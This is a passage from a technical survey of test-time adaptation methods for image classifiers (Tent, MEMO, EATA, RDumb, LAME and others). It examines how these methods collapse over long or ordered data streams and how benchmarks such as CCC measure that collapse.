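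Lee described the method as equivalent in effect to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy term, since both push predictions towards certainty. Grandvalet and Bengio had shown that self-training, an older procedure in which a classifier labels the examples it is confident about, optimizes a special case of their objective with $\lambda = 1$.

The two losses have very different effects on uncertain predictions, however. In the two-class case, the pseudo-label loss is the negative logarithm of the favoured class's probability $p$, and the size of its gradient with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$. At $p = 0.70$ this is 0.30, and adding that to the log-odds raises the probability to about 0.76. At $p = 0.51$ the gradient is 0.49, against 0.01 for entropy. Pseudo-labels thus have the greatest effect where the classifier is close to guessing, which is why Mummadi and colleagues considered them worse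 than entropy.

A confidence threshold avoids much of this problem. When Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, they used only predictions above a tuned threshold as pseudo-labels. This gave an error of 15.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 41.2% on CIFAR-100-C, between the results for the statistics alone and those for Tent.

Mummadi and colleagues proposed replacing both losses with the logarithm of the ratio between the favoured class's probability and the combined probability of all other classes. With two classes, the gradient with respect to each score has magnitude 1 at every level of confidence, so confident predictions keep contributing. Because the loss has no lower limit, the network must be designed to keep its scores from growing without bound. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* lists such losses among current methods and notes that they work only as well as the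 confidence measure they rely on.

### MEMO: one image and many altered copies

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, found a way to use entropy with a single picture. Their method does not need a batch of different images, because it makes its own batch from altered copies of one. For each test image it works as follows:

1. Make up to 64 altered copies with AugMix, a program that combines simple operations on images and leaves out those resembling the benchmark's corruptions.
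2. Average the network's predicted probabilities over the copies.
3. Take one gradient step on all the weights to lower the entropy of this average.
4. Classify the original picture with the new weights, then return to the trained weights before the next picture.

For networks with batch normalization, the method also mixes the picture's own statistics into the training statistics, with $N = 16$.

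The entropy of the average differs from the average of the entropies. Suppose a classifier gives one copy of a picture a 95% probability of "cat" and another copy a 95% probability of "dog". Each prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the average of the entropies is also 0.29 bits. But the averaged prediction is 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. To lower the entropy of the average, the network has to become confident and give the same answer for every copy.

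In the two-class case, with $B$ copies and an average probability $\bar{p}$ for "cat", the push on copy $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{B}\,\ln\!\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}\;\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

If three copies have "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the average is 0.7 and the step pushes all three towards "cat", including the copy classified as a dog. Minimizing the entropy of each prediction separately would push that copy further towards "dog". MEMO can therefore change the answer for the original picture when the classifier labels most of its copies differently, which avoids the trivial solution for single predictions. If the classifier is wrong about most of the copies, the step pushes in the wrong direction.

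Zhang and colleagues compared MEMO with Tent on four networks, including two 50-layer networks that other researchers had trained for robustness. The table shows the results for a standard 50-layer network and a vision transformer. The ImageNet-C figures are errors relative to AlexNet's, while the figures for ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, are ordinary error percentages.

| Method | 50-layer network, ImageNet-C | 50-layer network, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-C | Transformer, ImageNet-R |
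|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 76.7 | 63.9 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| Average over altered copies, fixed weights | 77.9 | 61.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| Statistics mixed with those of one image | 71.4 | 61.1 | 48.0 | 51.1 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| Statistics from 256 images | 61.6 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 51.0 |
| Tent with a reset after every batch | 64.7 | 61.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Tent without resets | 54.4 | 57.7 | 46.8 | 50.7 |

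On the 50-layer network, Tent without resets performed far better on ImageNet-C, where thousands of images share one corruption. With a reset after every batch, it did worse than the statistics alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Tent used batches of 64 images and the statistics came from 256. Even so, the gradient step apparently helped mainly because its small changes added up over many batches.

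MEMO was better than Tent on both benchmarks for the transformer, where the methods that rely on many images gained less. Updating all the transformer's weights with Tent improved its ImageNet-C figure from 46.8 to 44.7 but raised its error on ImageNet-R to 74.1%, compared with 52.3% for the unadapted network. On ImageNet-A, the standard version of Tent raised the transformer's error from 73.9% to 82.1%. MEMO lowered it to 69.8%, though averaging over the copies without updating the weights did slightly better, at 68.9%.

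Averaging was also nearly as good as MEMO on CIFAR-10-C, lowering the error from 22.5% to 19.9%, while MEMO lowered it to 19.6%. When MEMO minimized the average of the entropies instead of the entropy of the average, its error rose only to 20.0%. Requiring consistent answers therefore contributed a small part of the benefit, at least on these images.

MEMO is slow because it prepares and processes many copies of every picture. With 64 copies, it took nearly a second per picture on the 50-layer network, compared with 0.025 seconds for adapting the statistics to that one picture. Using four copies cut MEMO's time to about 0.1 seconds and kept a significant part of the gain.

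Resetting the network after every picture also helps keep MEMO stable. When Zhang and colleagues let MEMO keep its changes from one picture to the next in preliminary experiments, the network tended to give every picture the same label with the highest possible confidence. To prevent this, they suggested updating only the normalization layers, as Tent does, or penalizing large departures from the trained weights.

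## Collapse in long runs and how it was measured

When Zhang and colleagues let a network keep MEMO's changes from picture to picture, it eventually gave every picture the same label. Researchers call this collapse and have since found it in many methods that train a classifier on its own predictions for a long time. Papers use the word in two senses, and often alongside the related terms forgetting and error accumulation.

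### What counts as collapse

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, use the word in the broad sense, for accuracy below that of the unadapted model. If $A_t(D)$ is the accuracy of the adapting model at time $t$ on a set of images $D$, and $A_0(D)$ is the accuracy of the unadapted model, then the model has collapsed when

$$A_t(D_t) < A_0(D_t)$$

where $D_t$ are the test images arriving at that time. Forgetting is the same comparison on images from the original training distribution. A model can therefore forget without collapsing, as long as it still does better than the unadapted model on the current images.

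In the strict sense, a collapsed model predicts one class, or a handful of classes, for every input. On a stream with 1,000 equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right 0.1% of the time. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tracked collapse in ETA, a method that minimizes entropy only on selected predictions. Every 1,000 batches, they counted how often the network predicted each of ten fixed classes. At first it predicted a wide range of classes, but the variety dropped abruptly, and in the end the network never predicted any of the ten.

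Error accumulation, in which a model trains on its own mistakes, can lead to either kind of collapse.

Three cases show that these problems can occur separately. In *AR-TTA*, Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) tested a network on CIFAR-10.1 in batches of ten images. The unadapted network was right 88.3% of the time. Recomputing only the normalization statistics on each batch lowered accuracy to 81.3%. This is collapse in the broad sense but not in the strict one, since a network that gave every image the same label would score about 10%. No weights had changed, so there was no error accumulation, and restoring the training statistics would undo the damage completely.

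The language model that Lazaridou and colleagues updated got worse on older text but better on new text, which is an example of forgetting without collapse.

Lim and colleagues also measured a long decline without collapse. They ran ETA on pictures from 109 classes in four visual styles and repeated the sequence of styles 20 times. Its accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first pass to 34.2% on the last, still above the unadapted network's 32.5%. This decline is consistent with errors accumulating before a collapse, but falling accuracy alone does not prove the cause.

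Anyone who uses an adapting model faces a practical difficulty here, because measuring accuracy requires labels. The strict form is easier to notice, since it appears in the predictions themselves. Lim and colleagues average the network's class scores over a batch, turn the averages into probabilities $\hat{p}_c$, and compute

$$C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \ln \hat{p}_c$$

The measure is the negative entropy of the average prediction over a batch. With 1,000 classes it runs from about −6.9, when the batch as a whole favours no class, to 0, when all the probability is on one class. On a difficult stream, its absolute correlation with the network's accuracy was 0.88. Without labels, however, nobody can tell whether lopsided predictions come from a collapsing model or from data that really contain mostly one class.

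### Why the first tests missed it

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-C one corruption and severity at a time, restarting from the trained weights each time. Each test had 50,000 images, or about 780 gradient steps with batches of 64. Press and colleagues later measured ETA's accuracy over a run of this length, using four corruption types not in the main benchmark. Accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or about 200 steps, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A 780-step test mostly captures the rise and the peak.

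The CoTTA paper introduced a longer test in 2022. The test runs through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, 750,000 images in all, and the model carries its changes from one corruption to the next. This was long enough for Tent to do worse than the unadapted network, averaging 15.6% accuracy against 18.0% in Press and colleagues' runs.

Other methods still looked safe. ETA scored 43.8% and showed no sign of decline. CoTTA was clearly losing accuracy but finished ahead of the unadapted network, so it was unclear whether it would level off or keep falling. Press and colleagues concluded that the test was too short. They also objected that the corruptions differ greatly in difficulty, so a drop in accuracy may only mean that a harder corruption has begun, and that every change is abrupt, whereas nightfall or dust settling on a lens is gradual. Results also depended heavily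 on the order of the corruptions. Over ten different orders, a method using the log-ratio loss of Mummadi and colleagues averaged 12.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

Average accuracy over a run can also hide a collapse. Suppose the unadapted network scores a steady 34%, and an adapting network scores 48% for the first 70% of the stream and 20% for the rest. The adapting network's average of 39.6% looks like an improvement, although it ends the run 14 points below the unadapted one. Press and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the number of images seen.

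*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) still used a short test for collapse, a stream of 256 batches that cycles through six corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% at first and 76.4% when the noise returned 160 batches later. The paper rightly limits its finding to the length it tested, since ETA in the experiment above took about 200 batches to reach its peak.

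CIFAR-10-C may be a poor benchmark for studying collapse. Press and colleagues ran Tent on its severity-5 corruptions, repeated endlessly, and the network had not collapsed after 100 million images. A long stream is therefore not enough to cause collapse, and they took this as a reason to test on data of ImageNet's scale. A milder decline does appear on small benchmarks. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) replayed CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C two and three times over, and Tent's accuracy dropped by 3% on CIFAR-10-C and 4% on CIFAR-100-C.

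### Continually Changing Corruptions

Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to correct these faults. One run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the concatenated ImageNet-C. With batches of 64, a method takes about 117,000 gradient steps.

Every image carries two corruptions, and one fades out as the other grows. Press and colleagues made the change smooth by dividing the original five severities into steps of 0.25, from 0 to 5. To measure how hard each mixture is, they applied it to 5,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 network. There are 210 ordered pairs of corruption types and 441 pairs of severities, so this took about 463 million images.

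These measurements let them hold the difficulty of a run nearly constant. A stretch of the stream works as follows:

1. Start with one corruption, say motion blur, at a severity where the unadapted network's accuracy is close to the target.
2. Draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, depending on the chosen speed. Crop and mirror them at random, then apply the current mixture.
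3. Either lower the blur by 0.25 or raise the second corruption, say Gaussian noise, by 0.25. Choose the path that keeps the unadapted network's accuracy closest to the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the blur is gone, then bring in a third corruption.

The targets are 34% for the easy setting, 17% for medium and 2% for hard. In the hard setting, every transition passes through 41 mixtures, the maximum, so both the old and the new corruption reach full severity. An average medium transition has 34 mixtures and lasts about 68,000 images at the middle speed. Three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders of corruptions make 27 runs.

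The benchmark's 7.5 million images are made from ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, so each picture appears about 150 times in a run, with a different crop and usually a different mixture of corruptions.

### The results and the control

Press and colleagues compared seven published methods that train at test time, plus two simpler procedures. The control recomputes the normalization statistics on each batch and takes no gradient step. RDumb, their own proposal, runs ETA and resets to the trained weights every 1,000 steps. Among the published methods, CoTTA resets a small random share of the weights at every step, and EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50, averaged over whole runs.

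| Method | Strung-together ImageNet-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics on each batch, no gradient step | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Log-ratio loss | 12.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
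| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is the clearest example of what the shorter test missed. It was the best of the published methods on the strung-together corruptions, but its accuracy was 1.1% on the medium setting of CCC, which is about equally difficult.

The control differs from Tent only in leaving out the gradient steps. It beat the unadapted network by 8.5, 10.6 and 5.3 points in the three settings, while Tent did worse than the unadapted network by 30.2, 15.9 and 1.0 points. The control was unharmed by an equally long stream with the same changes in corruption, so the accumulated gradient steps caused Tent's damage. The control cannot accumulate errors because it keeps nothing from one batch to the next.

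The control is also a better baseline than the unadapted network for judging whether a model benefited from learning from its own predictions. In the easy setting, ETA did not collapse by the broad definition, since its 41.4% accuracy is well above the unadapted network's 34.1%. But it is below the control's 42.6%, so the gradient steps slightly lowered accuracy over the whole run. EATA and RDumb beat the control in all three settings, and no other method beat it in any.

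### How many methods collapsed

The paper states its main finding in several ways. According to the abstract, "all but one" of the state-of-the-art methods eventually collapse. The introduction reports that seven methods do worse than the unadapted model, and claims that all current methods collapse "sooner or later". The conclusion makes the narrower claim that all methods collapse in some settings.

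The abstract is right about the ResNet-50. Six of the seven published methods fell below the unadapted network in at least one setting, and EATA did not. The count reaches seven only with the results for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. On the medium setting, EATA lowered the transformer's accuracy from 42.0% to 38.5%. On the strung-together ImageNet-C, EATA had seemed to help the same transformer, raising its accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%. When Press and colleagues increased EATA's penalty to 1.5 times and twice its usual value, accuracy fell further, to 27.8% and 16.5%.

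They also ran EATA on eight other networks. It improved all of them in the medium setting. In the hard setting it improved the six convolutional networks but lowered the accuracy of all three transformers, with the largest drop on ViT-B/16, from 22.0% to 8.6%. RDumb also collapsed on one of the transformers, Swin, by the paper's own definition, though only by a small margin. It scored 8.0% in the hard setting, against 9.3% without adaptation.

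The claim that methods collapse "sooner or later" is therefore stronger than the evidence. After 7.5 million images on the ResNet-50, EATA was well ahead of the unadapted network in every setting, and Tent did not collapse over 100 million images on CIFAR-10-C. The control, which the paper also lists among the adaptation methods, never collapsed. The tables do support the conclusion that a method can work on one network or stream and fail on another, with no sign of the failure in the shorter tests.

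EATA was the only published method to avoid collapse on the ResNet-50, but the version tested differed slightly from the published one. EATA's penalty depends on an estimate of how important each weight is, which the official code computes from 2,000 clean ImageNet images. Press and colleagues reasonably held that a method should not see such images during testing, so they used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead.

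### The benchmark in 2026

Lim and colleagues ran many newer methods on CCC in one code base, again with a ResNet-50, and the table lists a selection. SAR ignores test images that produce large gradients, PeTTA strengthens the pull towards the trained weights as the model drifts, and ROID keeps averaging its adapted weights with the trained ones. The last row shows Lim and colleagues' own method, which resets some layers when predictions become too concentrated.

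| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Collapse remains common. Of the ten methods tested without add-ons, seven fell below the unadapted network in at least one setting. The other three, SAR, PeTTA and ROID, stayed above it in every setting, but SAR and PeTTA always did worse than the control had in Press and colleagues' runs. Only ROID beat the control. With selective resets, ROID scores about 15 points higher than the control on the medium and hard settings. Without resets, however, ROID averaged 14.3% on a ViT-B/16 in the hard setting, slightly less than the unadapted network's 14.8%. The standard deviation of 8.2 points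 suggests that it collapsed in some runs but not others.

Some figures differ from those reported in 2023. In the hard setting, EATA scored 8.7% in 2023 but 0.8% in the later study, so the method that survived the first study collapsed in the second. In the medium setting, ETA scored 1.1% in 2023 but 19.0% in the later study, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The different versions of EATA may explain some of this. Small differences can also determine whether a method near the edge of collapse does collapse, so a single reported average is a poor guide.

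Many papers also shorten the benchmark. *Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (2024) used 300,000 images. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026), a small study by a single researcher, used streams of one million images and only the medium setting. Its method, which resets the network when its entropy changes abruptly, reached 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for resets at fixed intervals.

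The setup in *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) specifies only 50,000 images per stream, a 150th of the original length. Its hard-setting results for the ResNet-50 are about 7 points worse than those of Lim and colleagues, and the paper warns against comparing absolute scores across studies. On the ViT-B/16, the two studies even rank the same methods in opposite order:

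| ViT-B/16, hard setting | Lim and colleagues | *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring* |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| ROID | 14.3 | 24.0 |
| ROID with selective resets | 28.1 | 16.0 |

Resets nearly double ROID's accuracy in the first study and cut it by a third in the second. Stream length is a plausible reason, since an unprotected method may never collapse on a short stream, in which case resets only discard what the network has learned. Neither ranking is a safe guide for a system that has to run for an unknown length of time.

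### From synthetic corruptions to real streams

At 30 images a second, a run of CCC would last just under three days, which is not long for a camera that works around the clock. The benchmark is less like real use in other ways.

The benchmark contains no clean images, so it cannot measure forgetting. A ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, but only 34% in the easiest setting. In the hard setting it gets 1.5% right, and nobody would deploy a classifier that inaccurate, whether or not it adapts. The images also come in random order, so each batch mixes classes, whereas a real camera records the same things for minutes at a time.

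The regular timing of the corruptions also affects the results. Lim and colleagues made a version in which each corruption lasts a random length of time and tested it on one order of corruptions in the hard setting. With the regular schedule, resetting every 1,000 steps raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. With the random schedule, ROID reached 16.5% without resets and 16.0% with them.

Sójka and colleagues compared methods on CLAD-C, a set of real driving images in the order in which cars recorded them, with natural changes in place, weather, lighting and traffic. They trained the network on the first sequence and tested it on the next five, 17,092 images in all. They also used SHIFT, which comes from a driving simulator, training on clear daytime scenes and testing on 380,667 images covering 14 combinations of weather and time of day. All methods worked on batches of ten images and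 reset only if a reset was part of the method.

| Method | Real driving | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| New statistics on each batch, no gradient step | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Tent | 71.5 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| SAR | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| CoTTA | 72.6 | 77.4 |

Every method in the table fell below the unadapted network on both streams, so by the broad definition all of them collapsed. But the cause on the real stream was different from the one in CCC. The control alone lost 10.2 points, and the gradient steps then improved the result by at most 1.5 points. The control had held up through 7.5 million synthetic images, but it failed here within 17,092 real ones. Sójka and colleagues attribute this to small batches of similar images, which give poor estimates of the statistics. On the longer simulated stream, the gradient steps also did harm, leaving Tent 2.4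 points below the control and CoTTA 7.7 points below it.

The same batches of ten had worked well on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, where the new statistics raised accuracy from 18.1% to 26.9%. Sójka and colleagues concluded that tests on artificial corruptions do not reliably predict how a method will do in practice. Such corruptions shift the statistics of the whole stream so far that even a rough new estimate beats the old one. On the driving images, the unadapted network was already right four times out of five, and adaptation could add little.

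Recordings from wearable motion sensors show a similar pattern. *NOTE* (2022) tested a network that recognized people's activities from sensor data in its natural order. Recomputing the statistics raised the average error from 62.6% to 68.6%. Error fell for the three of seven wearers on whom the unadapted network had done worst, but rose for the other four, in one case from 44.7% to 73.8%.

Natural change over years is also difficult for adaptation methods. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) tested them on yearbook portraits, pictures of products and vehicles whose designs have changed, and satellite images. When the classes stayed equally common, all the methods did well on the portraits. Methods that adapt the network's features failed completely on the products and vehicles, and nearly every method failed on the satellite images.

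Some results on real streams are better, but they come from gentler tests. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, used the longest continuous recordings they could find in several collections, including wildlife cameras, motion sensors, brain activity during sleep and social-media posts. Tent improved accuracy by 0.45 points on average, but on the sleep recordings it lowered accuracy for all three networks they tried, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. They reset the model every 100 samples to limit the accumulation of errors, so their results don't show what happens when Tent's changes build up over a long recording.

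*StreamTTO* (2026) reports a model that adapted over long real recordings without any resets. Its task is depth completion, filling in a full map of distances from a video and a few measured points. The evaluation covered 12 complete recordings, with separate errors for each of the first three five-minute intervals and for everything after the 15-minute mark. Continuous adaptation remained competitive with periodic resets, including late in the recordings. The measured distances may explain the difference from Tent, because they give the model outside information that can correct it, while a classifier that minimizes entropy has only its own predictions.

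## Ordinary test conditions that break adaptation

Adaptation can also fail over a short run. On the driving images of Sójka and colleagues, recomputing the normalization statistics lowered accuracy by 10 points within 17,092 images. Tent did well in tests with batches of 64 or more images, one corruption at a time, and classes in random order, conditions that real use often lacks. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) removed each condition in turn and measured the effect.

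### How a test batch distorts the statistics

Tent normalizes each channel with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. This works when the batch is a representative sample of images with the same distribution shift.

Small batches give poor estimates of a channel's mean. Suppose a channel's average response varies between images with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 64 images then differs from the true mean by about 0.13 on average, and the mean of 4 images by about 0.5. With a single image, the batch mean is that image's own mean, so subtracting it removes all information about how strongly the image activates the channel compared with other images.

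When a batch mixes corruptions, no single mean fits all of its images. In the earlier fog example, a channel had a mean of 2 in training and 5 in fog. Suppose that low contrast lowers the mean to 1, and that a batch contains equal numbers of foggy and low-contrast images. The batch mean is then 3. Subtracting it centres the foggy images on 2 and the low-contrast images on −2, when both should centre on 0. Subtracting the training mean would have centred them on 3 and −1, so using the batch mean helps the foggy images and hurts the low-contrast ones. The standard deviation also grows from 1 to about 2.2, because it now includes the distance between the two groups.

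When one class dominates a test batch, normalizing with the batch's statistics weakens or removes the feature that identifies that class. Suppose a channel averages 4 on dogs and 0 on everything else. In a batch where a quarter of the images show dogs, the mean is 1, so subtracting it leaves dogs at 3 and the rest at −1. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 4, so dogs end up at 0. *NOTE* describes this as normalizing away an image's content when the aim was to remove its style.

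### Tent under the three conditions

Niu and colleagues ran Tent on ImageNet-C with three networks. One used batch normalization, one used group normalization, as Sun and colleagues had, and one used layer normalization, which is the usual choice in transformers and, like group normalization, works on one image at a time. Batches contained 64 images except in the single-image test. In the class-order test, the images arrived sorted by class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

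| Network | Severity | Unadapted | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, 15 corruptions mixed | Tent, classes in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 5 | 18.0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 3 | 39.7 | 0.2 | 41.1 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 5 | 30.6 | 21.5 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 3 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 |
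| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 5 | 29.9 | 47.7 | 16.5 | 47.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 3 | 53.8 | 69.2 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

With one corruption at a time and shuffled classes, Tent had raised the batch-normalized network's accuracy from 18.0% to 42.6% at severity 5. Under each of the three new conditions, Tent left the network close to useless. Adapting on one image at a time gave 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Niu and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a 32nd of its usual value for this test, so an oversized step is an unlikely cause. In a separate test of batch sizes, accuracy fell sharply when batches had fewer than 8 images, which agrees with Schneider and colleagues' finding that new statistics needed about 8 images to beat the old ones.

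The mixed stream contained 750,000 images, so its length may explain some of the drop in accuracy. But when Press and colleagues ran Tent on the same 15 corruptions one after another, it kept 15.6% accuracy over a stream of the same length. Although the two results come from different code bases, the gap between 15.6% and 2.3% is large enough to suggest that mixing the corruptions caused much of the drop.

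Larger batches raised accuracy on the mixed stream at severity 5 from 2.3% with 64 images to 8.3% with 256 and 16.4% with 1,024, which is still below the unadapted network. Niu and colleagues credited better estimates of the statistics. But they used the same learning rate for all batch sizes, and adapting over the stream takes about 730 gradient steps with a batch of 1,024, compared with 11,700 with a batch of 64. The gain could therefore also come from taking fewer harmful steps.

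### Networks that normalize each image separately

Group and layer normalization do not depend on the batch, and the two networks that use them avoided the near-total failures. The transformer gained 15 to 18 points in five of its six tests, but the group-normalized ResNet did worse with adaptation than without it in four of its six.

Its results with one image at a time and with classes in order are almost the same, 21.5% and 22.0%, so neither condition seems to be the cause. Niu and colleagues found that Tent also made this network worse on shuffled images with balanced classes at severity 5, where the batch-normalized network did well. This network's weakness is severe corruption, and on Gaussian noise they saw it start to predict the same class for every image just as the size of its gradients spiked.

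The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. In the class-order test at severity 5, Tent raised the group-normalized network's accuracy on brightness changes from 69.2% to 70.5% but lowered its accuracy on fog from 33.6% to 1.8%. The transformer's accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and from 9.4% to 32.7% on Gaussian noise. But it fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise, which looks much like Gaussian noise to a person, and from 26.3% to 12.0% on frost.

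The three networks differ in more than their normalization layers, since the transformer has a different architecture and was trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A fourth network, ConvNeXt, helps separate these factors because it is convolutional but uses layer normalization. When the test images were ordered by class, Tent lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 47.7% to 29.4% at severity 5 but raised it from 65.4% to 67.5% at severity 3. Layer normalization thus kept ConvNeXt far above the batch-normalized ResNet's 2.1%, but did not guarantee a gain.

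### Test-time training under the same conditions

Rotation training held up better. Niu and colleagues wanted to start from the same pretrained networks, so they could not use the method exactly as Sun and colleagues had designed it. They added a rotation branch to each one and trained only that branch for ten passes through ImageNet. During testing, the method trained on 20 altered copies of each image and kept the changes to the network for the next image.

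On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the method raised the batch-normalized network's accuracy from 2.2% to 21.2% with one image at a time and to 24.6% with 16. It did not fail on single images as Tent did because the copies supply a batch. The group-normalized network's accuracy rose from 18.0% to about 41% at every batch size from 1 to 16. The group-normalized network did about as well on mixed corruptions as on each corruption separately, whereas the batch-normalized network always did worse. Unbalanced classes lowered accuracy only moderately.

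The transformer was the exception. Its results with rotation training varied widely between runs that differed only in image order, although it was the best of the three networks for Tent. So a network that suits one adaptation method may not suit another. Rotation training took 3,600 seconds to process 50,000 images on one GPU, compared with 110 seconds for Tent.

### Streams in their natural order

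Video and sensor recordings naturally produce unbalanced batches. A car's camera on a motorway records mostly other cars, and a sleeping person's motion sensor records hours of one activity. *NOTE* compared methods on shuffled images and on the same images ordered so that classes came in runs. It drew uneven runs at random for CIFAR-10-C and sorted ImageNet-C by class. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified at severity 5 by a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50.

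| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, classes in runs | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| New statistics, no gradient step | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 97.0 |

Every method that had roughly halved the error on shuffled CIFAR-10-C pushed it above 70% when images of the same class arrived in runs. Normalizing with the test batch's statistics raised the error by 31 points over the unadapted network, and Tent's gradient steps added only 3 more.

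A further experiment confirms that the order of the images caused the damage. The researchers kept 64 past images in memory, replacing them so that the network's predicted classes stayed balanced, and adapted on these images instead of the latest batch. With ordinary batch normalization, this gave an error of 27.5% on the ordered stream and 25.8% on the shuffled one. Larger batches also reduced the damage, but they delay each prediction.

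Three real recordings showed the same pattern. On driving images with artificial rain, the unadapted network misclassified 12.3%. Recomputing the normalization statistics raised this to 35.4%, and Tent raised it to 39.6%. On phone-sensor recordings, both methods raised the error from 50.2% to 56.0%. The full method, which combines the memory with a special normalization layer, reached 10.9% and 45.4%. Developers have to build that layer into the network before training, so the full method cannot be applied to a model that is already trained.

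In *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) described a second effect of ordered classes, which does not involve the statistics. Minimizing entropy moves the decision boundary away from the images in the current batch, so if several batches in a row contain only one class, the boundary keeps moving in the same direction.

The cat-and-dog example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a batch contains three cats with log-odds for "cat" of 0.5, 1 and 2, and the only adaptable weight is a shift $b$ added to every score. One gradient step of size 1 to reduce the mean entropy raises $b$ from 0 to 0.175, and a second batch of similar cats raises it to 0.36. A dog that would have scored −0.3, and been classified correctly, now scores 0.06 and is classified as a cat.

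This failure does not show in the training loss. Boudiaf and colleagues ran Tent with three learning rates on a stream sorted by class. Accuracy collapsed at two of the three, but the entropy loss behaved as intended, so someone without labels would have had no usable sign of trouble.

### Correcting the answers instead of the weights

The method that Boudiaf and colleagues proposed, LAME, leaves every weight alone. It adjusts only the predicted probabilities for the current batch, so that images with similar features receive similar answers. If $q_{ik}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ for image $i$, and $w_{ij}$ measures how similar the features of images $i$ and $j$ are, LAME repeats the following update until the corrected probabilities $z$ stop changing:

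$$z_{ik} \propto q_{ik} \, \exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij} z_{jk}\Big)$$

Suppose the network gives an image a 40% probability of "dog" and 60% of "cat", and three similar images, each with a weight of 0.5, are certainly dogs. The factor is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The corrected probability of "dog" is $0.4 \times 4.5 / (0.4 \times 4.5 + 0.6)$, or about 75%. Neighbouring frames in a video usually show the same thing, so this correction tends to be right.

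LAME raised accuracy by 6.7 points on average over three ordered streams, two of them made from videos. On shuffled, balanced images it did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy by about half a point. *NOTE* found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C, where LAME lowered the error from 42.3% to 36.2% when images of the same class came in runs, and raised it to 44.1% when the images were shuffled. LAME therefore benefits from the ordering that breaks Tent, but it cannot repair the features of a corrupted image.

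Some methods assume that batches are balanced. SHOT, a method from 2020, makes each prediction more confident while keeping the average prediction spread over all classes, which prevents the network from giving every image the same label. Niu and colleagues object that this constraint is unreasonable when a stream shows one class for a while. According to *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, ROID instead estimates the mix of classes from the batch's average prediction, and favours no class when that average looks uniform.

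### Tuning on the conditions of the test

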